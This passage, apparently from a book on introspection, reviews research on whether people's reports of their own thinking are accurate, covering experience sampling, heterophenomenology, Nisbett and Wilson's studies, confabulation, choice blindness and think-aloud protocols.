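Edward Titchener, an English psychologist at Cornell University, denied this. He held that every experience is made up of sensations, images and simple feelings, and he reported finding images even for very abstract ideas. When he thought of meaning in general, he saw the blue-grey tip of a kind of scoop digging into a dark mass. His students found faint images, scraps of inner speech and muscular tension where the Würzburg observers had found nothing. Titchener argued that the Würzburg observers had reported what they were thinking about instead of describing the experience of thinking about it.

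The Würzburg psychologists could reply that Titchener's scoop accompanied his thought without being the thought. Nothing about a scoop makes it mean "meaning", and someone could picture the same scoop while thinking about gardening. Each side could therefore explain away the other's reports, and neither had any evidence except reports. Each laboratory had also trained the observers who tested its theory. Velmans notes in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* that when both laboratories tried to list the distinct sensations people can have, Külpe's found fewer than 12,000 and Titchener's more than 44,435. The difference seems to have come largely from how each had trained its observers.

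In 1993, Christopher Monson and Russell Hurlburt reexamined the original reports and argued that the observers had agreed more than their professors did. Observers in both camps described thinking something definite with no clear image, but the camps disagreed about whether something sensory, too faint to notice, must have been there. If Monson and Hurlburt were right, better observers would not have ended the dispute, because it was about how to interpret the same descriptions.

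### A beeper in the pocket

Hurlburt, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, developed a method that avoids some of these problems. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random during an ordinary day, and they note what was in their experience just before each beep. According to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* (2017), they collect about six moments over three hours, and investigators interview them within 24 hours. The interviewers always first ask what, if anything, was in the person's experience at the moment of the beep. They then try to clarify what the person means by words such as "thinking", and to set aside everyone's assumptions about what the answer ought to be. Participants repeat the process on four to ten days, since most people are not very good at it at first.

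When the beeper sounded, one of Hurlburt's participants was wondering whether the friend giving her a lift that afternoon would come in his car or his truck. She was quite sure she was wondering this, though she had no inner voice asking the question and pictured neither vehicle. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, and Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) describe it as an explicit, definite thought experienced without words, images or any other symbols. Bühler's observers reported something very similar.

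Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten such moments from each of thirty students and published the results in 2008. Five kinds of experience were common:

| Experience | What the person is aware of | Average share of moments |
|---|---|---|
| Inner seeing | a picture in the mind | 34% |
| Inner speaking | saying words silently | 26% |
| Feeling | an emotion | 26% |
| Unsymbolized thinking | a definite thought without words or images | 22% |
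| Sensory awareness | a sensation that holds the attention, such as the coldness of a glass | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a moment can contain several of these at once. They are averages, and people differ greatly. *Response* (2017), a reply to a critic by Hurlburt's group, reports that the frequency of inner speaking ranges from near zero to nearly 100%, depending on the person. *Toward a phenomenology of inner speaking* (2013) reports that inner speaking is usually like speaking in one's own voice, with its normal intonation but without any sound.

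Other methods have produced much higher figures. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review, describes an early study in which students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep. They reported an interior monologue in about three quarters of the samples, compared with 20–25% for inner speech in Hurlburt's interviews. The questionnaire may have created some of that monologue. A student who had been wondering about a friend's truck has to put the thought into words to write it down, and can easily assume the words were there all along. An interviewer can ask whether the words came before or after the beep, but one who expects to find unsymbolized thinking may talk people out of words they did have.

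Hurlburt thinks that people's general beliefs about their inner lives are poor evidence. "Basically everybody—or almost everybody—thinks they have inner speech all the time," he told Popular Science in *Not everyone has an internal monologue*. He and his colleagues compared two questionnaires with the beeper method and concluded that the questionnaires exaggerate how often people talk to themselves. Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024) reject that conclusion in *Comparing incomparables*. One of the questionnaires, which Brinthaupt had helped to design, asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations. Someone who always silently talks to herself when she has lost her keys can truthfully answer "very often", even if she is hardly ever doing so when a beeper sounds.

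### People who report little inner speech

The psychologist Henry Schlinger raised a different doubt. If someone says that she rarely talks to herself, the simplest explanation may be that she talks to herself without noticing, perhaps because she never learned to label it as talking. Asking her again would not resolve the doubt, since it would apply equally to her second answer.

In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan used a questionnaire to select just over ninety adults who reported either very little inner speech or a great deal, then compared how well the two groups did on several tasks. Those who reported little were worse at remembering lists of words in order and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme, which is easiest to do by saying both names to oneself. The groups did equally well at switching between adding and subtracting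 and at comparing shapes. The differences in memory and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the tasks.

These results count against Schlinger's explanation. If both groups talked to themselves equally and one merely failed to notice, that group's trouble with rhymes would be hard to explain. The questionnaire answers seem to reflect something about how people think, even if they are a poor guide to exactly how often people talk to themselves. The results don't show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely, although Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed a name for that condition, anendophasia. The people who reported little inner speech still got most of the answers right, so they presumably had some other way of doing the tasks.

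The woman at the bus stop may therefore never have heard the words "half an hour" in her mind. Like many people, she might have told Hurlburt that she just knew she would be late. The beeper method reveals less about her reasoning as a whole, because each sample covers only a second or two and a random beep will rarely come during a calculation. Psychologists who want the whole sequence usually ask people to think aloud while they work on a problem.

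### Does understanding feel like anything?

If people can have a definite thought without words or images, there may be an experience of thinking that is not sensory. Philosophers have debated this since the 1990s under the name "cognitive phenomenology". Suppose the driver announces that the bus will not stop at the pharmacy. The woman understands him, and a tourist next to her who speaks no English does not. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Charles Siewert and David Pitt think part of the difference is the experience of understanding itself. Jesse Prinz and Peter Carruthers think sensations, images and emotions account for all of it.

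The announcement is not a very good test, because the woman hears separate words where the tourist hears a continuous stream of sound. She may also picture the walk back from the next stop and feel annoyed.

An ambiguous sentence is better, since the same person can hear it both ways. "He put out the lantern" sounds the same whether he extinguished the lantern or set it outside, yet something seems to change when the listener switches between the two meanings. In 1972, the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson used a whole passage of this kind. It tells the reader to arrange things into groups, not to do too many at once, and to repeat the procedure later. People who knew in advance that it was about washing clothes found it much easier to understand and remembered about twice as much of it as people who didn't.

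Prinz can answer that readers who know the topic picture clothes and a washing machine, and that the woman briefly pictures a lantern going dark or standing on a step. Siewert can reply that he has looked for such images and often finds none. Prinz can always suggest a fainter image, to which Siewert can always reply that the image isn't the thought. This nearly repeats the argument between Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists.

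Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet added the argument that a concept can change an experience without being part of it. This argument does not require finding an image in every case. Someone who learns that a confusing drawing shows a cow will see the lines differently, but the change is in how the lines look. Similarly, understanding a sentence may alter how it sounds, what one attends to and what one feels, and people may mistake these changes for an experience of the meaning. Siewert's contrasts show only that understanding affects experience, which both sides accept.

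Pitt's main argument, from a 2004 paper, starts from self-knowledge. He pointed out that someone who is consciously thinking that the bus is late can tell, without inferring it, that she is thinking and not seeing or hearing. She can also tell this thought from her other thoughts and identify it as the thought that the bus is late. Pitt argued that she could do all this only if thinking has a kind of experience found nowhere else, and each thought has its own version of that experience.

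The weak point in Pitt's claim is the word "only", because a monitoring mechanism like Nichols and Stich's could identify a thought whether or not it feels like anything. Carruthers would add that people infer what they are thinking, even though it seems to them that they know it directly. Twin Earth creates another difficulty. On Putnam's view, the woman and her double there have thoughts with different contents when they think about "water", but those thoughts would presumably feel the same. Pitt can answer that the experience goes with whatever content the two women share, but that narrows his claim.

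Proving either side right would not show what form the mechanisms of thought take. Suppose Pitt is right, and every thought about buses includes a distinctive experience of BUS. The woman would know from this experience that she was thinking about a bus. But her brain could produce it from a symbol for buses, or from a network that stores nothing about buses in any one place. Because the experience recurs, there is reason to expect the brain states that produce it to have something in common. But they could share only an end result that the brain reaches by a different route each time, like the answer "true" in Network A.

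If Prinz and Carruthers are right that people experience only words, images and feelings, that would not count against a language of thought, because its supporters never claimed that people experience its symbols. Hurlburt's term "unsymbolized thinking" can mislead for the same reason. His participants' brains may have been using many symbols even though the participants were aware of none.

### Heterophenomenology as a procedure

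Dennett wanted a way to use reports like these without first deciding whether they are true. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, explains that "heterophenomenology" means the phenomenology of someone other than oneself, phenomenology being a catalogue of how things seem to a person. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record what the subject says and does, including any buttons she presses to give an answer.
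2. Transcribe the recording, leaving out coughs and correcting slips of the tongue.
3. Interpret the transcript as a series of speech acts, such as assertions, questions, corrections and requests.
4. Compile from these a catalogue of what the subject believes about her experience.
5. Look for whatever in her brain and surroundings explains why she has those beliefs.

During the first four steps, investigators set aside whether the beliefs are true. They read the transcript as they would a novel, working out what is true according to the text. Dennett admitted that this can be a slightly creepy way to treat people. He imagined someone bursting into his laboratory to warn him that the building was on fire, while he calmly wrote this down as the subject's belief.

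The catalogue contains beliefs, but the investigators don't need to take a view on what beliefs are made of. Dennett compared beliefs to horsepower, which accurately measures an engine even though there are no horses inside it. In a comment on the philosophy blog Brains, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski concluded that heterophenomenology will therefore never settle which kind of representation the brain uses.

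The philosopher Joseph Levine objected that a theory of consciousness has to explain experiences themselves, not just what people judge about them. Dennett answered that if the woman had an experience she doesn't believe she had, it would be as inaccessible to her as to the investigators, so she couldn't add it to the data. He also argued that if she believes she had an experience that she didn't have, her belief is what needs explaining. His first point is less secure than his second, because an experience she never formed any belief about might still leave traces in her behaviour or her brain.

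Dennett discussed such a case himself. Experimenters flash a word on a screen and cover it with a pattern so quickly that people sincerely deny seeing a word. When then asked to complete a word beginning with "fri", people shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid", and those shown "scared" are more likely to write "fright". As with the unattended sentences in Lackner and Garrett's experiment, people may have forgotten the word at once or never been conscious of it. The catalogue records only that it seemed to them there was no word. Dennett thought a good theory might eventually favour one explanation, for example if the brain had picked up something about the word that, in every other known situation, people can detect only consciously. The subjects would then learn from the theory whether they had been conscious of the word.

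Dennett insisted that psychologists had long been using the method. He counted Hurlburt's interviews as an example, since they too gather what someone else says about her experience. He ruled out research in which the investigator is also the only subject. Scientists may try an experiment on themselves to get ideas, but they then have to repeat it with people who don't know what it is for. By this standard, the Würzburg and Cornell experiments were both flawed because the observers knew what the researchers hoped to find. Dennett also warned against too much trust between investigator and subject, citing Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintended movements.

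### The woman's transcript

Suppose an investigator meets the woman as she gets off the bus and asks what went through her mind before she left home. She says, "Well, I saw it was twenty to six, and I thought, half an hour, I'll never make it, so I got the bus."

Interpreting even this takes some care. "Well" can go. In saying "half an hour", she is telling the investigator what she thought, not how far away the pharmacy is. "So" expresses a claim that one thing led to another. "I thought, half an hour" could mean that she said those words to herself or only that she had some such idea. The investigator has to ask which, preferably without suggesting an answer. If she says that she did hear the words, the catalogue reads as follows:

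- She believes that she looked at the clock and then thought about the walk.
- She believes that she said "half an hour" to herself.
- She believes that she realised she would be late before she decided on the bus.
- She believes that this is why she took it.

The radio in the next room does not appear, even if the forecast of rain affected her.

Each belief now needs an explanation, and often the simplest is that the belief is true. If recordings of her brain and muscles showed activity typical of silent speech at the right moment, that would help explain why she believes she talked to herself. But if they showed that she was already getting ready to run for the bus before she had done the sum, the researchers would need to explain why the sum seems to her to have come first. Perhaps she remembers the events in the order that makes the best story, or perhaps she did the sum on the bus and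 never had a memory of when she did it. The fourth belief is the hardest to check this way, because a recording of what happened does not show what would have happened if she had not thought about the time.

### Aspirin and evil spirits

The British psychologist Max Velmans proposed an alternative that he called critical phenomenology. Like Dennett's method, it uses reports alongside evidence about the brain and allows that any report may be mistaken or incomplete. But investigators begin by assuming that subjects really have the experiences they are trying to describe. They also rely on their own experience. For example, a researcher setting up a study of masked words will usually check whether the mask hides the word from her before testing anyone else. Velmans saw this check as part of the science rather than a preliminary to it.

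Velmans's main example was pain. Medical researchers published over 148,000 papers on pain and its relief between 1966 and 1998, and they measured pain mostly by asking patients to rate it. Velmans asked how aspirin could remove the felt quality of pain if that quality were only a false belief.

Velmans (2001), *Heterophenomenogy versus Critical Phenomenology*, published a correspondence in which Dennett said he had no doubts about the reality of experience and was neutral only about its nature. People once blamed whooping cough and tuberculosis on evil spirits, and someone who denies that the spirits exist can still accept that people cough. In the same way, Dennett accepted that people are in pain but denied that pain has the special private properties that philosophers call qualia.

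Velmans replied that this isn't neutrality, and he was right, because someone who compares belief in qualia with belief in evil spirits has already decided that qualia don't exist. But Dennett's procedure doesn't depend on his theory of consciousness, and an investigator could follow all five steps while believing in qualia. *A philosophical critique of heterophenomenology* argues that Dennett's appeal to normal scientific practice depends largely on using the word "heterophenomenology" in more than one sense. It is certainly more plausible that psychologists follow his procedure than that they share his theory.

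Dennett challenged his critics to name an experiment that his method would forbid, and Velmans challenged him to name one that critical phenomenology would forbid. Neither produced an example that satisfied the other. The philosopher David Chalmers accepted that both views allow the same experiments, but said they differ in how researchers interpret the results. He thought most researchers treat a report as a guide to experience unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. Dennett disagreed, and pointed out that if psychologists had believed people who said they rotated images in their minds, nobody would have needed to time them.

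This disagreement matters much less for reports of reasoning. Velmans would start by accepting that the woman experienced a silent "half an hour", while Dennett would start by accepting that she believes she did. But both would have to test her claim that this thought made her take the bus, because someone can report her experience reliably and still be wrong about what caused her to act.

### Novelists and witnesses

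Dennett often wrote that people can be wrong about their own consciousness, but in *Consciousness Explained* he gave the subject "total, dictatorial authority" over the account of how things seem to her. He compared this to Arthur Conan Doyle's authority over the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, which nobody can say Doyle got wrong.

Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, objected that Dennett contradicted himself. Doyle couldn't be mistaken about the chair because there was no chair. If reports of experience were like that, people couldn't get them wrong, yet Dennett claimed that people wrongly believe they see fine detail across their whole field of view. Schwitzgebel thought a subject is more like a witness in court, who decides what goes into her testimony but can't make it true by saying it.

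Schwitzgebel also considered whether people might be wrong about their experience and still right about "what it is like". His five-year-old son thought the refrigerator light was always on, because it was on whenever he looked. The boy was wrong, though in a sense it was as if the light were always on. Similarly, one could say it is as if people saw everything in detail, because they see detail wherever they look. But philosophers use "what it is like" for the experience itself, not for what the experience resembles, and people could be wrong about the resemblance too.

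Elsewhere, Dennett made the weaker claim that a report may be wrong without anyone being able to correct it. Schwitzgebel answered by imagining the only person who has ever visited a certain island. She describes a flower there in detail. Botanists know many closely related flowers from nearby islands, all of which differ from her description in one respect, and they know why an amateur would easily make that mistake. They could reasonably correct her without having seen the flower.

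Dennett replied that people describing their experience are like cavemen transported to the present, who would have to call a pencil something like a thin woody plant with a black centre that leaves marks. Such a description can be sincere and useful without being literally correct. Schwitzgebel liked the comparison but pointed out that a metaphor is not a fiction, since a caveman would be right to call the pencil's centre black and wrong to call it green.

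Schwitzgebel's witness is the better model, and the five steps work with it. The investigator lets the woman finish her account without contradicting her, as a court does, and then checks it. The only authority the woman needs is the right to say, "No, that isn't what I meant." If the investigator writes down that the woman pictured the pharmacy door, and the woman says she only thought about it, the investigator should change the catalogue, though this doesn't mean the woman is right about what she experienced.

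### Telling good reports from bad ones

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini complained, in *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, that Dennett gave no way to tell which utterances reliably show what a subject believes. People lie, joke, misunderstand questions and say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Dennett recommended his catalogue of beliefs as a way to avoid spurious data, but the catalogue would itself be spurious if it relied on such utterances.

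Miłkowski answered that the method is for experiments with cooperative participants, and that interpreting anyone from the intentional stance already involves standards for recognising lies and jokes. This is a fair reply as far as insincerity goes. An investigator can rephrase a question, ask it again later and check whether the answers are consistent, just as an experimenter might find out what people took "bank teller" to mean in the Linda problem.

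Piccinini's other objection is harder to answer. In a thin sense, someone believes whatever she sincerely says she believes. In a thicker sense, a belief is a state that occurs in her head, and she can sincerely assert something without being in that state. Piccinini thought psychologists want to know about beliefs in the thicker sense, which they can't always infer from what people say. He preferred to infer whatever the total evidence supports. When his daughter says at dinner that she isn't hungry, he sometimes concludes that she isn't, and sometimes that she doesn't like the food. He hardly ever concludes only that she believes she isn't hungry.

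Dennett regarded Piccinini's proposal as heterophenomenology under another name. The fifth step does require inference from the total evidence. But Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion creates a problem for the fourth step. A subject who answers an investigator commits herself to a sentence, so by his definition the catalogue lists her opinions about her experience. She may have formed some of them only seconds earlier, because someone asked. If "half an hour" first came to the woman when the investigator spoke, the catalogue will be correct about what she now thinks but misleading about what she thought at the clock.

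Hurlburt's method reduces this risk by asking people about a moment that has just passed and training them over several days to say when they don't know. It can't remove the risk, because participants still have to find words for whatever they experienced. Reading the transcript more closely can't remove it either, since the woman would have said the same thing in the same tone if she had done the sum before she left the house.

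## Experiments that compare reported reasoning with its causes

The woman says she took the bus because she would have been late on foot. To check an explanation like this, investigators need evidence about the action's cause that doesn't come from the person who acted. They usually get it by changing one feature of the situation for some people and not for others. If the change affects what people do, and nearly everyone denies that it affected them, some of them must be wrong.

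### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected the evidence that made this method famous. In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. According to their fuller 1978 account, the share of people who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

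This tests whether people know which considerations made the difference to what they did, and some of them clearly didn't. But we can't tell from the study which people those were. If position had had no effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, but about 21 chose the pair on the right. Position may therefore have changed the choice of only about eight of those 21, and the rest may have been right to deny that it did.

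Someone who said that her pair had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings, but it may have seemed finer to her, and that may be why she chose it. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position probably affected the choice only indirectly. People tend to look at a row from left to right, and if each pair seems at least as good as the last, they will prefer the one they looked at most recently. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking study isn't about introspection at all, because the researchers asked people what caused their decision and didn't ask them to describe making it. That is a good reason not to take the study as evidence that people can't observe themselves making a decision. But people usually claim to know the causes when they explain themselves, so their mistakes about causes still matter.

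In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cases, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations could have been correct, because half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway.

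Nisbett and Wilson also relied on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most didn't find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. People then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

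Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. Even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would for anyone else's. A weight on a string seems a plausible source for the idea of a pendulum, but the position of stockings on a table does not seem a plausible reason for liking them. On this account, people give correct explanations when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The pharmacy's closing time is both, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect the woman's explanation to be right more often than not, but they would deny that she got it by observing her own thinking.

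They admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in everyday life. They added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the people's reports of what had influenced them.

People can also be wrong about what they thought. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students gave their opinions on thirty issues, including whether to bus children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued persuasively for the other side. Most of those who had supported busing changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the answers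 could be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately. Those who had taken part had apparently worked out their earlier opinions from their current ones, much as the three-year-olds did when they said they had expected pencils in the sweet tube.

### Causes that may have had no effect

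An experiment can show that people are wrong about a cause only if the cause really had an effect. Some of the effects that Nisbett and Wilson relied on have not held up well.

In a 1970 study by Michael Storms and Nisbett, people with insomnia took a placebo before bed. Those who believed it would make them alert reported falling asleep 28% sooner than before, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness instead of worrying about it. Those who believed it would relax them took 42% longer. When asked why their sleep had changed, people mentioned exams, roommates and girlfriends, and insisted they had forgotten about the pills as soon as they took them. Nisbett and Wilson treated this as a failure of self-knowledge. But other researchers in the mid-1970s could not reproduce the result. If such pills don't affect sleep in this way, the people who said the pills hadn't mattered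 were right.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people supposedly feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. According to the theory, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion should change that opinion more than people who had no choice. Participants in these experiments hardly ever described anything like this process. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of one standard version of the experiment, in which 39 laboratories tested almost 5,000 people. Having a choice made no detectable difference to how much people changed their opinion. This makes the earlier participants' failure to mention the process much less surprising, though it doesn't refute the whole theory.

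The evidence about bystanders is stronger. In the 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress if others are present, and a large 2011 meta-analysis confirmed this. Latané and Darley asked people "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the others had influenced them, and people always said no. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit it. But people who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference, which suggests that most of the participants were sincere.

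### Explaining an answer after the fact

Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for the sincere accounts that patients with severe memory loss gave of events that had never happened. Later research showed that healthy people do something similar when they explain their own choices.

Wason and Jonathan Evans found an example in 1975, using the selection task. When the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other, many people turn over the A and the 1 and miss the 2. When the rule is that a card with an A on one side does *not* have a 1 on the other, people still tend to choose the A and the 1, but this time they are right, because an A on the back of the 1 would break the rule. A simple explanation is that people pick the cards the rule mentions, whether or not it contains a "not".

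With the negative rule, people said they were looking for a card that would prove the rule false, which is a sound reason. When the same people then got the positive rule, they made the usual mistake and said they were trying to prove the rule true. If the insight they had expressed a few minutes earlier had guided their first choice, it should have helped them with the second. In a 1976 follow-up, Evans and Wason told different groups that different answers were correct and asked them to explain why. People confidently justified whichever answer they had been given, including the wrong ones.

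The 1976 study shows that people can easily produce such justifications, but not that they always do so when they explain their own answers. The 1975 study is better evidence of that because the people in it had chosen the cards themselves, so it tests whether they knew what influenced them. It also casts doubt on the order in which they presented their reasoning, because they may have chosen the cards first and looked for reasons afterwards.

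In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a teenager known as P.S. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two hemispheres of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. The researchers briefly showed a chicken claw on the right of a screen, where only his left hemisphere could see it, and a snowy scene on the left, where only his right hemisphere could. P.S. then pointed to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

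The researchers knew why he had chosen the shovel, but his left hemisphere, which produced most of his speech, had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes up explanations for what a person does. The case is good evidence that people can give a reason without noticing that they lack information. But P.S. was one patient with an unusual brain, and surgery had cut his left hemisphere off from the information it needed. People with intact brains might use such information when they have it and guess only when they don't.

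### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when individual healthy people give reasons for a choice that could not have been their reasons for making it. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

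People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%, at the time. Even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces were fairly dissimilar, they noticed no more than 27%. Most of them explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde. These are clear cases of confabulation if the speakers were sincere, since dark hair can't be why anyone chose a blonde. But other people described the face they had chosen. One said he had picked a woman because she smiled, although the woman in the photograph he was holding looked solemn.

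Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reports need special evidence. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, just as a good forgery's resemblance to a real banknote is no reason to think that most banknotes are forged. The results show that we can't identify confabulation by listening for hesitation or vagueness.

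In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled what they thought was their favourite again, but the researchers had secretly swapped the two. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, other researchers have widely replicated the basic finding, including with moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

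### Noticing and saying nothing

These figures depend on people saying that they noticed. A polite participant might see that he has the wrong photograph but not mention it. His explanation would then not be confabulation, because he would know it was false.

In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues tested whether people speak up more readily if they have reason to doubt the experimenter. Their first experiment used a computerised version of the faces task with 77 students and three switches. Between the first and second switches, some students saw a fake Windows error message. An actor posing as a researcher then came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. On the second switch, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher reported that they had chosen the other face,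 compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. The groups no longer differed clearly on the last switch. The difference on the second switch might mean that students who had met the incompetent researcher became more willing to complain, or that they looked more carefully once they expected mistakes.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to separate noticing from reporting. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between colour photographs, and the researchers switched eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 185 of the 328 switches at the time. When the researchers later told them about the switches and showed them all the pairs, participants correctly picked out 115 of the 138 switches they hadn't reported. Whether or not participants reported a switch, their pupils had widened when the wrong photograph appeared,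 as pupils do when people are surprised.

Ten people never mentioned a switch during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing them. Many of those who reported only some switches had thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake.

The results were less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white photographs of faces, which are closer to the original study. The 23 people in this second experiment reported 110 of 184 switches at the time, but later recognised only 20 of the 68 cases that counted as unreported. Their pupils widened at the unreported switches too, so they may have noticed more than they remembered. But wider pupils show only that the brain responded to the mismatch, not that the person was aware of it. The brain may have used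 information the person couldn't report, as in the experiment with a different sentence in each ear.

Grassi and colleagues probably overstate their case when they suggest that people do notice the switches. They ran their experiment on a computer, where it is easy to imagine a mistake, whereas someone holding a photograph has much less reason to suspect a switch. But their results do mean we can't assume that all of the 87% of switches that went unreported in 2005 led to sincere confabulation. Explanations that mention features of the wrong face are also weaker evidence of confabulation than they seemed, since some people may have been knowingly playing along.

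Claire Petitmengin and colleagues showed in 2013 that the way people are questioned also matters. They repeated the choice blindness experiment but, for some choices, had a trained interviewer help people describe how they had chosen. In this kind of interview, the interviewer helps people recall the moment of choosing and asks what they looked at first, what they did next, and how they knew they had decided, but avoids asking why. People detected 80% of switches after such an interview and 33% without one.

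Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can learn about their decisions if they make the right kind of effort. Morris (2021), in *Invisible gorillas in the mind*, makes a similar suggestion, comparing unnoticed mental processes to visible things people miss when attending to something else. The interviews helped people remember which face they had chosen, but spending minutes going back over a choice could improve memory for the face without revealing anything about why they chose it. To show that the descriptions were accurate, the researchers would have needed separate evidence of what each person looked at and in what order, for instance from an eye tracker.

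### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They recommended having people say whatever goes through their minds as they work on a problem, without explaining or justifying it. If the task takes only a few seconds, people can also report their thoughts immediately afterwards. After a longer delay, they forget some and may fill the gaps by guessing. They also have to guess when asked why they did something if the reason never entered their thoughts.

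Mental multiplication shows how such reports can be checked. Suppose someone working out 24 × 36 says "a hundred and forty-four... seven hundred and twenty... eight hundred and sixty-four". She has evidently multiplied 36 by 4 and by 20 and added the results. Someone who says "nine hundred... eight sixty-four" has probably multiplied by 25 and subtracted 36. Each method produces different intermediate numbers, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion about the method. This tests whether people can report what they thought and in what order. It also gives some evidence of the operations they used, though not of how the brain carries them out.

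To test whether thinking aloud changes how people think, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011, with almost 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Simply thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did, with an average correlation of −0.03. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than those who worked silently, so asking for reasons does affect thinking. Both kinds of speaking made people slower. The meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud has little effect on how well people do most tasks, but it doesn't show that they mention everything that matters.

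Describing something that is hard to put into words can make it harder to remember. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who had watched a video of a bank robbery were 25% worse at picking out the robber if they had first described him. A large replication by Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014, *Registered Replication Report*) found that people were 4% less likely to identify him if they described him right after the video, but 16% less likely if they did so twenty minutes later. Someone who explains her choice of a face may therefore remember the face less well.

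### Counting, remembering and taking shortcuts

Response times offer another way to check reports of reasoning, as they did for mental rotation. In 1987, Robert Siegler asked young children to do simple sums and to say after each one how they had done it. One method is to start from the larger number and count up by the smaller one, so that a child doing 3 + 9 says "9, 10, 11, 12". The time this takes should depend on the smaller number. Children said they had used this method on 36% of the sums. On those sums, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in average solution times. On sums where they reported another method, it explained at most about 40%. If the children had been making up their reports, the smaller number should not have predicted solution times so much better on the sums where they reported counting up from the larger number.

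Roland Grabner and Bert De Smedt found similar support in adults in 2011 by recording electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings differed between problems whose answers people said they had remembered and problems they said they had worked out, in ways that earlier research had linked to remembering and calculating. This is evidence that people can report a broad feature of how they solved a problem, but not that they could have described the electrical activity itself.

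In 2001, Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft gave adults simple arithmetic problems with different instructions. Some instructions suggested that people usually remember such answers, and others that people often use strategies such as counting. The instructions strongly affected which methods people reported. They also affected response times, so some people may have changed their methods, and not just their reports, to fit what the researchers seemed to expect. Either way, a researcher who mentions possible strategies in the instructions can't assume that the reports show what people would otherwise have done.

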